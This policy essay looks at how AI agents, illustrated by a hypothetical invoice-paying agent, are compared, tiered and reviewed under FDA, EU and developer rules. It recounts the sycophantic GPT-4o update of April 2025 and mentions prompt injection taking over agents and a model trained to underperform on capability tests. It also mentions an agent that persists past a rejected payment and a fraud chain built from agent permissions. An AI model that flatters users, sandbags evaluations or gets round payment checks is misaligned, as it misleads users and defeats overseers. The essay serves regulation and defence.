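The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the largest is safe and gives the others similar safeguards, it can use the largest as the reference.

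A developer whose model qualifies doesn't have to bring in independent evaluators before release, give them free access to the model afterwards or publish a summary of its report. If the model qualifies for every risk the developer has identified, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office. It still has to assess the model and explain to the AI Office why the comparison holds. These exemptions mostly remove outside scrutiny, which is unfortunate because an outsider is more likely than the developer to notice that two models differ.

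The Code avoids some of the weaknesses of substantial equivalence, the comparison behind 510(k) clearance:

| Weakness of device comparisons | The Code's rule | How well it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tested the first device | The reference needs a full assessment, unless it predates the Code | Partly |
| A manufacturer may know little about a rival's device | The developer needs detailed knowledge of the reference | Well |
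| A device can combine features of several predicates | Each comparison is with a single model version, but nothing prevents a different reference for each risk | Partly |
| Small losses add up along a chain | Scores must not rise, but developers may disregard minor increases, and there is no limit on the number of steps | Weakly |
| A failed device can remain a predicate | If the reference loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the full process | Better, but slowly |

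The exception for older models resembles Congress's decision in 1976 to leave existing devices on the market. It should do less damage, because the most advanced new models usually outscore those of mid-2025 and so can't use them as references. The risk of a long chain of references is harder to judge, because a reference must have completed the "full" assessment and the text is unclear about whether a model that used the exemptions has done so. If it has, it could serve as the reference for the next model.

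The company behind the invoice agent couldn't adopt this rule unchanged. The Code treats a lower score as reassuring, which makes sense when the danger is that a model helps someone build a weapon. But an invoice agent with a less capable model will probably make more wrong payments.

The Code's rule on changes is more useful here. A developer must update its report whenever something has materially undermined the case for the model's safety. The Code's examples include further training, access to additional tools, more computing power while the model runs, new uses, and serious incidents involving a similar model. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it must complete a new full assessment before releasing the changed model. This duty applies whether or not the model gets a new name, but the developer decides what counts as material.

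### Comparisons in developers' own frameworks

Developers have included similar exemptions in their own policies. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a new model needed a comprehensive assessment only if it was "notably more capable" than the last model that had one. That meant at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation, adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

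This guards against drift better than a predicate chain does, because the reference stays the same until the next comprehensive assessment. Two successive threefold increases in effective compute would add up to a ninefold increase over the reference and trigger a new assessment, although neither would alone. The time limit also catches slow change. But effective compute is a rough guide to danger, and a small amount of extra training can change a model's behaviour a lot.

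Other exemptions depend on marginal risk, the extra danger a model adds beyond that of models rival companies have already released. The EU Code exempts a model from its security commitments, which are meant to prevent theft, if the model is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. However, the exemption includes no method for comparing models with uneven abilities, such as one that is worse at most things but better at virology.

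Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 assessed whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. Companies often revise these documents, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

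The reasoning behind marginal risk is partly sound, since withholding help that anyone can get elsewhere prevents little harm. But the standard falls each time someone releases a more dangerous model. Suppose ten companies in turn release models that each add 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious attack. Each company could call its own contribution small, but together they would have added 2 points. A model's presence on the market also doesn't show that anyone found it safe. Similarly, the ASR XL hip descended from hips that their makers had abandoned.

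Marginal risk is relevant only if the harm would probably happen anyway. If the invoice agent sends a supplier's money to a fraudster, the fact that a rival's agent makes the same mistake for other customers does not excuse it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had done well in its tests, then withdrew it within days. GPT-4o was a chat model, but an agent's developer could easily make the same mistake.

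OpenAI builds such an update by training the model further, first on examples of ideal answers and then with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. Its engineers test many small adjustments separately, then combine them and evaluate the result. This time the adjustments were meant to make better use of user feedback, more recent data and the model's memory of earlier conversations. One adjustment rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up.

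Each adjustment had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

Before release, offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. Users also seemed to like the new version in an A/B test, which gave it to a small share of them and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process did not test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned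 malicious users.

OpenAI trusted its metrics over its testers' unease and released the update. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the update reached many people even in a few days.

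Afterwards OpenAI made several changes to its process:

- It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process.
- Problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release, even on the strength of testers' impressions and against good A/B results.
- Some updates would go first to volunteers.
- The company would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected the effect to be slight.

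Testing the adjustments separately could not have ruled out a bad combination. Ten adjustments can form 45 pairs, as well as larger groups. OpenAI did test the combined model, but its tests did not measure the trait that had changed. A new version can match the old one on every existing test and still be worse in a way nobody thought to test.

The invoice agent could easily inherit such a fault. A more agreeable model might give in when a supplier insists, in a third angry email, that its bank details have changed. The developer would miss this if its tests included no such emails. OpenAI also recovered quickly because it still had the old version to restore. A company that updates its agent should keep the last approved version ready to run, although restoring it won't recover money the agent has already sent.

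### Changes approved in advance

Medical device rules assume that a product will stay largely the same after it goes on sale, so a significant change usually requires another submission to the FDA. In 2019, the agency proposed an alternative for AI software, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. Covington notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020. The manufacturer submits the plan with its application, and the FDA reviews the two together.

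The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts. The manufacturer first describes the specific changes it intends to make. It then provides a protocol for making them, which covers how it will manage data, retrain the model, evaluate performance and release updates. Finally, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how it will reduce the risks. The FDA reissued the guidance in August 2025 and says it applies to all three main routes to market.

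For the invoice agent, a plan might allow the developer to retrain the document reader each month to handle new invoice layouts. The protocol could require the new version to make no more than 12 mistakes on 10,000 new test invoices, with separate limits for forgeries and new bank accounts. The new version would then handle 5% of invoices for a week before it took over the rest. If it failed at any point, the old version would stay in place.

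A manufacturer that follows its plan doesn't need a new submission for each change. For a PMA device, the change must be consistent with the plan and the device must remain safe and effective, according to the Congressional Research Service. A significant change outside the plan still goes through the ordinary process, and planned changes should stay within the device's intended use. The invoice agent's plan could therefore cover a new invoice layout, but not letting the agent negotiate contracts.

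Under the 2022 law, if a manufacturer has changed a device under a plan, only the version that the FDA originally cleared or approved can serve as a predicate. Otherwise a rival could compare its product with a version that no reviewer had examined.

Such plans suit narrow programs better than generative AI. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a health law firm's account, points out that it may be hard to specify in advance how a generative system will change. OpenAI could have written "make better use of user feedback" into a plan for GPT-4o, but the update would still have gone wrong unless the protocol had included a test for sycophancy.

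In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA suggested a broader check that doesn't depend on predicting each change. The manufacturer would repeat its premarket benchmarks at intervals and after a change to the model, instructions, information sources or safeguards. In Question 22, the FDA asks which changes a manufacturer could simply document in its own quality system. According to Arnold & Porter, the options range from such internal documentation to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect.

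Lenz also notes that under the current quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release, but a generative device's performance may drift without any distinct change. A manufacturer that waited for its own engineers to change something before retesting could miss this drift.

### When the supplier changes the model

In Question 24, the FDA asks how a device manufacturer should detect and evaluate a supplier's changes to the foundation model. The agency mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers.

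The main technical control is version pinning, in which the developer asks the supplier for one fixed version of the model instead of the latest. Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate for pinning and for notice of changes. Hall Render also recommends audit rights, help with incidents and a contingency plan. Pinning gives the developer time to test a new version before switching to it. But suppliers eventually retire old models, so the developer needs enough notice to complete its tests. A small company may lack the bargaining power to get these terms from a large supplier.

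Pinning also gives the developer no information about how the supplier trained the model or where it tends to fail. To address this, the FDA has proposed a voluntary master file, in which the supplier would give the agency confidential information about the model's design, training data origins, known failures, health benchmark results and safeguards, along with any commitments to give notice of updates. With the supplier's permission, a device manufacturer could then refer to the file in its own application. In an interview with MedTech Dive, the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared this to existing files for drug ingredients. A gel capsule maker, for example, can show the FDA its recipe without showing it to the drug companies that buy the capsules.

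Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that manufacturers that refer to a master file would still have to demonstrate safety and effectiveness independently. This avoids one mistake of the predicate system, because a manufacturer couldn't cite the model's presence in other devices as proof that its own device was safe.

The file's main weakness is that it is voluntary. The FDA acknowledges in Question 25 that model makers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks model makers might use disclosure to attract customers who need the FDA's approval. That is plausible for a company that wants hospitals' business, but medical devices are probably a small market for the largest AI companies. Even a complete file would go to the FDA and not to the device manufacturer, who still might not know what an update had changed. The file would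 also be out of date after the next update unless the model maker revised it.

### A test for deployers

A company that deploys an agent can apply most of this without a regulator. Before it accepts an updated version, it could take three steps:

1. List everything that has changed since the last full evaluation, including the model, instructions, tools, permissions, users and kinds of work. If the supplier won't say whether its model has changed, treat it as a new model.
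2. Retest the complete agent, with all the changes combined, against the original pass marks. Add tests for any kind of failure discovered since then, and let experienced testers block the release if they can describe a serious concern.
3. Require a full evaluation, including evidence from real use where the first approval needed it, if the agent's permissions or intended use have widened.

The second step uses the original standard because small losses add up quickly when updates are weekly. Suppose the company approved the invoice agent at ten mistakes in 10,000 and accepted each new version if it made at most 20% more mistakes than the last. After 12 updates, the agent could make about 89 mistakes in 10,000. A fixed limit of 12 in 10,000 would prevent this if the company could measure the rate exactly.

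Another reason to compare an updated agent with versions older than the last one is that small increases in errors are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 12 mistakes per 10,000 invoices, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company would need to test each version on about 340,000 invoices, which few companies would do every week. To detect a doubling, it would need only about 18,500 per version. Four successive increases of 20% roughly double the error rate, so comparing the latest version with the original could reveal a decline that each weekly comparison had missed.

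| Change to the invoice agent | Evidence before release |
|---|---|
| New wording in routine emails to suppliers | The existing test suite |
| New instructions for reading invoices | The whole suite with some new cases, against the original pass marks |
| New model, whether the developer or the supplier changed it | The same, plus attacks by a red team and a trial on a small share of invoices |
| New tool that only looks up information | The same as for new instructions, plus tests with false or hostile information from the tool |
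| Higher payment limit, or permission to pay new accounts | Full evaluation |
| New kind of work, such as expense claims | Full evaluation |

Narrower permissions usually need less evidence. If the company lowered the payment limit from $5,000 to $500, it would mainly need to check that the limit worked and that clerks could handle the extra referrals.

Urgent security fixes need an exception, because an agent with a known flaw may be more dangerous than one with an untested fix. The company could install the fix at once, reduce the agent's permissions until the tests are complete, and have clerks handle the payments it can no longer make.

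The company should also set a date for the next full evaluation even if every update passes, as Anthropic's 2024 policy did with its six-month limit on accumulated improvements. Six months may be too long for an agent that changes weekly and moves large sums.

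## Where to draw the lines between risk tiers

Raising an invoice agent's payment limit requires new evidence because its mistakes can then cost more. Risk tiers simplify decisions about when to require such evidence. But every boundary gives developers a reason to stay just below it, so it matters what the tiers measure and how easily a developer can influence the measurement.

Suppose a developer sells four versions of the invoice agent, all with the same model, the same name and the same description, "accounts payable assistant":

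- The reporting agent reads invoices and payment records and sends the accounts department a list of anomalies.
- The drafting agent prepares payments, which a clerk checks and sends.
- The capped agent pays suppliers already on file, up to $500 per payment.
- The unlimited agent pays any sum and can change suppliers' bank details.

A useful set of tiers would separate an agent that can only report on a company's account from one that can move money out of it without a limit, since the second could empty the account.

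### What a tier can measure

| Basis for the tier | How to measure it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Read the developer's description and compare it with the marketing and with what customers do | Describe a narrow purpose and let customers discover the others |
| Severity of harm | Estimate the worst plausible loss from one wrong output | Exclude the riskiest users on paper without screening for them |
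| Autonomy | Count the actions that take effect before a person agrees to them | Add an approval button that people press without reading |
| Reversibility | Make test errors and record how many staff can undo, how fast and at what cost | Call a payment reversible because the bank accepts requests to return it |
| Breadth of permissions | List the access rights the agent holds in other systems | Divide the rights among several agents that work together |
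| Number of people affected | Count users and everyone else whose money, data or health is at stake | Count each customer as a separate small deployment |
| Model capability | Use benchmark scores or the amount of computation used in training | Train just below the threshold, or train the model to do badly on the tests |

Intended use is probably the easiest criterion to game because the developer writes the description. Companies waiting for clearer FDA rules on generative AI often stick to administrative tools, according to MedTech Dive. That is legitimate if the product does only what the company describes, but some products are close to the line. In 2024 Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives personalised wellness recommendations to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors, and said the feature needed no premarket submission.

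Developers can also lower the apparent severity of harm by choosing their users. According to Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes*, Limbic, the company with the telephone therapy agent, excludes people with psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, as well as frail patients over 80. Innolitics would rate the consequences of an error as limited, but says they might be moderate without these exclusions. The exclusions reduce the risk much more if Limbic screens for these conditions than if it only lists them in the instructions.

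Model capability is more useful for setting tiers when the danger comes from the model itself, such as help with building weapons. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Such a threshold would put all four invoice agents in the same tier, because they share a model.

The number of people affected matters because copies of an agent tend to fail together. If 1,000 companies used the capped agent and one fault cost each of them $5,000 a day, the total loss would be $5 million a day, even though each company might not consider its own loss an emergency.

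Some schemes combine several of these measures. Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, define four tiers for agents by the likely consequences of failure:

- Critical covers irreversible harm, with healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems as examples.
- High covers significant but recoverable harm, as in deploying code or managing financial accounts.
- Moderate covers limited consequences, as in scheduling or research assistance.
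- Low covers work that people can easily verify, such as drafts that a person reviews.

The definitions are sensible, but most of the examples are fields of work, which can give odd results. A hospital's appointment scheduler could be Critical because it is in healthcare or Moderate because it does scheduling. The capped and unlimited invoice agents would both be High because they manage financial accounts, even though the unlimited one could send a large payment to a fraudster, which is often impossible to recover.

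### The FDA's grid

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper proposes a risk grid for generative AI devices. The horizontal axis shows what the software does and how independently it does it. The vertical axis shows how much harm, from limited to severe, could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Risk rises from the lower left to the upper right. Crowell & Moring describe four levels of activity, which the table compares with the invoice agent.

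| Level of activity | Medical example | Nearest invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Informational, non-directive | A score for the risk of a future cardiovascular event | The reporting agent, if it only lists anomalies |
| Informational, action-directing | A strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care | The reporting agent, if it writes "do not pay this supplier" |
| Action-taking, supervised by a health professional | Prescribing a drug under a clinician's supervision | The drafting agent |
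| Action-taking, fully autonomous | Prescribing a drug alone | The capped and unlimited agents |

The vertical axis separates products that the horizontal axis would group together. An agent that independently prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat poses less risk than one that independently starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The same axis would separate the capped invoice agent from the unlimited one. Information alone can also rank high. According to Innolitics, the FDA gives a low rank to advice to use hydrocortisone on poison ivy, but a high rank to advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain or how to adjust an insulin dose.

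The FDA is considering ranking software that patients use themselves as higher risk, because patients may be less able than clinicians to recognise a wrong answer. It asks whether the same should apply when generalists use a tool made for specialists. Measurements and diagnostic tests could also rank higher, even when they recommend nothing, because users often can't check them. The invoice agent raises a similar issue, since a shopkeeper who does their own accounts might believe an anomaly report that an accountant could immediately see makes no sense.

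The FDA would judge how directive a product is by its substance, which makes the grid harder to game than a system based on labels. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make a recommendation less directive. A chatbot may begin with general information and gradually start telling the patient what to do, so the agency would assess whole, realistic conversations.

Lenz compares the grid with ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which considers the probability and severity of harm. On her reading, more autonomy means less oversight, and therefore a higher probability that a wrong output does harm. That is true for any given error rate, but error rates differ. If a supervised agent makes a mistake in one case in 100 and its supervisors catch half, mistakes get through in one case in 200. An autonomous agent that makes a mistake in one case in 10,000 would be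 much safer. The grid therefore shows how much evidence a product needs, but that evidence must still include how often the product fails.

Lawyers complain that manufacturers can't tell from the grid what to do. Covington points out that the FDA has not explained how the grid corresponds to device Classes I to III, or which generative AI products count as devices at all. Wilson Sonsini notes that the FDA did not intend the grid to determine a product's class or its evidence requirements. A manufacturer could agree with the FDA about its product's position on the grid and still not know whether it needed 510(k) clearance or premarket approval.

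The gap will be hard to close because the classes reflect how much control a device needs, while the grid measures autonomy and harm. The FDA is also asking whether autonomy and harm are the right two axes, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. For agents, reversibility and the number of people affected would be good candidates to add.

### The EU's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, classifies AI systems mainly by intended use. A system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under certain EU laws, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears on a list covering eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The list includes software that screens job applicants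 and software that assesses a person's creditworthiness.

Paying suppliers is not on the list, so even the unlimited agent would normally fall outside the high-risk rules. The reporting agent might fall under them if it also scored individual clerks on their mistakes, because the list includes systems that monitor and evaluate workers. Classifying the agents this way makes sense for a law that protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights. But a company that wants to protect its own and its suppliers' money can't rely on the list to decide how much evidence an agent needs.

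A system with a listed purpose is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm because it only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing human assessment, or prepares for an assessment that someone else will make. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must document its reasoning and register the system, and the authorities can overrule it.

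Companies may try to abuse the exemption for preparatory work. A recruitment company could say that its software merely prepares a shortlist, even though employers may never look at the applicants it leaves out. The Act largely prevents this by denying the exemptions to any system that profiles people, and ranking applicants usually involves profiling.

For most uses on the high-risk list, the provider assesses its own compliance with requirements such as risk management, record-keeping, accuracy and human oversight, rather than having to obtain premarket approval.

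The rules for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An agent released today could go through dozens of versions before either date.

### Levels of autonomy

Several researchers have proposed autonomy levels for agents, as engineers have for self-driving cars. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. The user can be an operator who directs the work, a collaborator who shares it, a consultant who gives advice when the agent asks, an approver who only signs off on certain steps, or an observer who can do little more than watch and stop the agent.

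These levels describe how people work with an agent, but they measure risk poorly. The drafting agent's user is an approver, while the reporting agent's user may be only an observer, because that agent can search the records without anyone's involvement. The reporting agent would then rank above the drafting agent, although it can't pay anyone. The capped and unlimited agents would share the top level.

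*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* (Cihon et al., 2025) scores an agent by inspecting its code for the impact of its actions and the oversight it receives. Inspecting the code costs less than running the agent and can't cause damage, but the code may not show which permissions each customer will grant the agent.

Boddy and Joseph would measure the model more directly, including its independence, its persistence, and how rigidly it keeps its preferences from one task to another. Persistence could matter for the invoice agent, since a persistent agent might look for another way to send the money after a payment is rejected. But if all four versions used the same model with the same settings, they would probably get similar scores, and regulators would still need to know what each version could do.

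### What happened when the FDA moved a boundary

Rogers provides the best evidence on what happens when a regulator moves products to a lower tier. He studied 12 types of device that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, and 56 types that it moved from Class II to Class I. He compared changes in each type with changes over the same years in three other sets of devices: types with similar figures before the move, types that treated similar conditions at similar risk, and types that the FDA moved only later. Each comparison guards against a different error. For example, comparing contact lenses with other eye products helps separate the effect of the move from the effect of a rise in demand for eye care, which should affect both.

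Moving a type of device from Class III to Class II had a large effect on innovation. Before the move, a type typically had about eight new patents a year and one new product submitted to the FDA, and both figures more than doubled afterwards. The number of companies submitting a device to the FDA for the first time rose from about one every ten years to seven. Companies with the least experience of FDA review increased their submissions by about 850%, compared with about 50% for the most experienced. After moves from Class II to Class I, the prices of outpatient procedures using the devices fell by 32%, though Rogers could link only 15 types of device to such procedures.

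Safety clearly improved only after devices moved from Class II to Class I, and Rogers credits this improvement mainly to the threat of lawsuits. Most of the improvement came from large companies. A small company can escape a large judgment through bankruptcy, and the share of small companies' injury cases that ended in bankruptcy rose sharply after the moves. Rogers therefore suggests that regulators require small manufacturers to carry liability insurance, which would give insurers a reason to check their products.

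Rogers puts the threshold for leaving Class III at about 30 years, and estimates that a type of device can leave Class II without an increase in serious harm once it is about 63 years old. More than 80% of Class III types and 25% of Class II types have already passed these ages, so he sees many candidates for lighter rules.

The thresholds are much less certain than they look. When Rogers used a different measure of harm, the link with age was only marginally significant for moves out of Class III and not significant for moves out of Class II. Fiedler also warns that the devices the FDA moved out of Class III were very different from those it left there, so the results may be of little use in predicting what would happen if the FDA moved the rest.

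For agents, the study supports starting new types in a high tier and allowing them to move to a lower one. Regulators could lower the tier after a set number of decisions by substantially the same agent, provided that someone had checked enough of them. Years on the market would be a poor measure of experience, since an agent that processes 10,000 invoices a day makes 3.65 million decisions a year, and switching to a new model makes some of that experience out of date.

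### Whether device classes still mean anything for AI

Rogers's results are useful only if the products in a class pose broadly similar risks, which Kim thinks is no longer true of medical AI. In the mid-1970s, expert panels classified devices using 18 questions, such as whether a device sustained life. The panels applied the questions inconsistently, but they considered individual devices. Now the manufacturer proposes one of several thousand existing categories, based mainly on intended use, and the device gets that category's class if the FDA agrees.

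Kim gives examples of devices with very different risks that share a category. The Therac-25, a radiation machine whose software faults killed and injured patients in the 1980s, is in the same category as a clamp that holds a patient's head still. Class II includes both software that analyses snoring and software that helps doctors assess a stroke within hours of its onset. Of the 1,247 AI devices he counted, only 16 (1.3%) were in Class III, compared with 22% of all devices that went through FDA review from 2016 to 2024.

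The low share in Class III is weak evidence by itself, because most AI devices help doctors read scans, and few sustain life or stay inside the body. Kim's stronger point is that the five largest categories of AI device, which contain nearly half of all such devices, have no special controls relevant to AI. Special controls are supposed to make Class II safe enough. If the FDA moved one of these categories to a lower class, it would also relax the rules for any unusually risky product inside it.

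Kim would base a device's risk tier on how critical its function is and how new and complex its technology is. Any device whose main function depends on a machine-learning model would be higher-risk by default. Novelty is a good reason for caution, but this default would work badly for agents because they all depend on such models. The reporting agent would start in the same higher tier as the unlimited one.

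### Why the tier should follow permissions

An agent's permissions are a better starting point. They differ between the four versions, and an auditor can check them in the company's own systems. They can also change while the label stays the same. An administrator might turn the drafting agent into the unlimited agent in a few minutes by ticking two boxes.

Basing tiers on permissions also gives developers a better incentive. A developer who reaches a lower tier by removing an agent's power to change bank details has made the agent safer. Security engineers call this least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it first among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, in a report by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries.

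The auditor should look at the agent's actual access, because a list of its tools may be misleading. An agent that works through a clerk's login can do anything that login permits, even if its developer built it only to read invoices. Ideally, the bank or payment system would enforce the tier by refusing any transaction outside it.

However, permissions can't be the only basis for assigning a tier. An agent with no power to act can do great harm if someone follows its advice, as the FDA's chest-pain example shows. The reporting agent would become riskier if the company dismissed the clerks who used to look for fraud. Permissions should therefore set the minimum tier, and a regulator or company should assign a higher one where people will rely on the agent's output without checking it.

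The table applies this to the four versions. It assumes 10,000 invoices a day and a company that can accept losing $5,000 a day to the agent's mistakes.

| Version | Worst result its permissions allow | Evidence before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting agent | It misses a fraud that people also miss | A test suite that includes past frauds, and a check that it can only read records |
| Drafting agent | A clerk sends a wrong payment | The same suite with payment decisions added, a shadow run on live invoices, and a check that it cannot send money |
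| Capped agent | It makes many wrong payments of up to $500 to real suppliers | At least 3,000 representative trials without a failure, attacks by a red team, and a controlled trial on a share of live invoices |
| Unlimited agent | It sends the company's money to a fraudster | A long controlled trial with low limits at first, and approval by someone independent of the developer |

The 3,000 trials come from the formula 3*VL*/*T*, where *V* is 10,000 decisions a day, *L* is a loss of $500 per failure and *T* is a tolerable loss of $5,000 a day. At $50,000 per failure, the unlimited agent would need 300,000 trials, and even those would not show how it responds to fraudsters who learn from their failed attempts. The drafting agent needs less evidence only if the clerks really check its drafts.

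Most companies probably don't need the unlimited agent. If 2% of invoices were above the limit or involved new bank details, the capped agent could refer those 200 a day to clerks and handle the other 9,800 itself.

### How low-risk actions add up

A regulator that rated each permission separately could still miss the danger. Suppose the developer adds three modest powers to the capped agent. It may update a supplier's email address, send a confirmation request to the address on file, and change the supplier's bank details once the supplier has confirmed them. A fraudster could then take the following steps:

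1. He writes to the agent as the supplier and gives it a new email address.
2. He asks it to change the supplier's bank details.
3. The agent sends its confirmation request to the new address, and he confirms.
4. The agent pays the supplier's next invoices into his account, each within the $500 limit.

Updating an email address defeats the check on all the other powers, even though it looks like the least dangerous of them. The limit doesn't help much either, because 40 payments of $500 come to $20,000. American banks face the same problem with money laundering. They must report cash transactions above $10,000 and add up a customer's transactions over the day, since criminals would otherwise split a large deposit into small ones.

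Agents are especially vulnerable to such sequences because outsiders can influence what they do next. Syed and colleagues cite a benchmark in which instructions hidden in outside content took control of an agent based on GPT-4, a much older model, in about a quarter of cases. Harmless-looking steps can also combine to cause harm without an attacker. If an agent gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a task takes 50 steps, about 5% of tasks will contain at least one error (1 − 0.999^50), and later steps may build on that error.

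The tier should therefore depend on the worst result the agent could produce by using its permissions in any order. If several agents can pass work to each other, the regulator should consider their permissions together. Otherwise a developer could sell one low-tier agent that edits supplier records and another that makes payments, and the pair would have nearly the same powers as the unlimited agent.

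Testing every sequence is impractical, since ten kinds of action allow 100,000 possible sequences of five steps. But the developer can work backwards from the result it most wants to prevent, such as a payment to a fraudster's account, and remove a step that every route to it includes. Accountants have long done this by barring the person who edits supplier records from approving payments. For the capped agent, a clerk could make all changes to email addresses and bank details, and the bank could limit the total paid to each supplier in a week.

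## What mandatory human review adds

If a clerk has to approve every payment, a fraudster must fool both the invoice agent and the clerk. Review may also stop failures that nobody thought to test for. Its supporters have four main reasons for making it a condition of deployment:

- People and agents tend to make different mistakes, so a clerk can catch some of the agent's.
- Someone is answerable for each payment and can explain it to a supplier or a court.
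- The clerk may know things that are in no file, such as a dispute with a builder over unfinished work.
- A pause before an irreversible act gives the company a last chance to prevent it.

Suppose the agent gets 30 of the day's 10,000 payments wrong and the clerk catches 60% of those, so only 12 wrong payments go out. The developer would need about 2,500 trials without a failure to show by testing alone that the agent makes at most 12 mistakes in 10,000 payments, but only about 1,000 to show that it makes at most 30. The clerk would therefore save the developer about 1,500 trials, but only if the clerk really catches 60% of the mistakes.

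### What Article 14 requires

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit its risks, its autonomy and its setting. Those people must be able to do five things:

- understand the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it malfunctions
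- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely, with a stop button or something similar

A separate article tells the company using the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

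Article 14 mostly requires that people be able to intervene. It requires them to confirm individual results only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face. At least two people must separately verify the match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities. For other high-risk systems, a trained supervisor with a stop button could be enough. Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the company with the invoice agent must decide for itself whether a clerk should approve payments.

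The Act does not say how many errors the overseers must catch. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, examined 41 policies on human oversight. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what such policies expect, and that the policies help governments adopt faulty algorithms by creating a false sense of security. He proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and provide evidence that their form of oversight works, before the public reviews the plan. Green relied on other researchers' experiments, and more have been published since.

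### The cost of wrongful stops

Reviewers also stop some correct payments. A clerk who wrongly stops 2% of good payments would stop about 199 of the day's 9,970 while preventing the 18 errors. Review is therefore worthwhile only if an error costs more than about 11 times as much as a wrongful stop (199/18), before counting wages.

Wages can easily cost more than wrongful stops. At a minute each, 10,000 checks take about 167 hours, or a full day's work for 21 clerks. If a clerk costs $30 an hour and each wrongful stop costs $10 in phone calls and late fees, the company spends about $7,000 a day, $5,000 of it on wages, to prevent 18 errors. That is about $389 per error, so the review saves money only if the average wrong payment would have lost the company more than that.

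In general, review is worth its cost when

*e* × *s* × *L* > (1 − *e*) × *f* × *C* + *w*

where *e* is the agent's error rate, *s* the share of errors the reviewer catches, *L* the loss from an error, *f* the share of good payments the reviewer wrongly stops, *C* the cost of a wrongful stop, and *w* the wages for one check. A company can't do much about *L*, but it can raise *e* by sending the clerk only the payments most likely to be wrong. Suppose ten of the 30 errors are among the 200 payments a day that exceed the agent's limit or involve new bank details.

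| | Review every payment for a minute | Review 200 risky payments for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the payments reviewed | 30 | 10 |
| Errors prevented, at a 60% catch rate | 18 | 6 |
| Good payments stopped, at 2% | 199 | 4 |
| Clerks' hours a day | 167 | 33 |
| Cost per error prevented | $389 | $173 |

Selective review prevents fewer errors, but probably the most expensive ones. It also gives clerks more reason to stay alert, because people whose alarms are nearly always false may stop raising them. Only about one stop in 12 is justified when clerks review every payment, compared with about three in five when they review only the risky ones.

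### Whether people catch a machine's errors

The best general evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of more than 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The difference was small but statistically clear, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination tended to do better than the person alone when the person was better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

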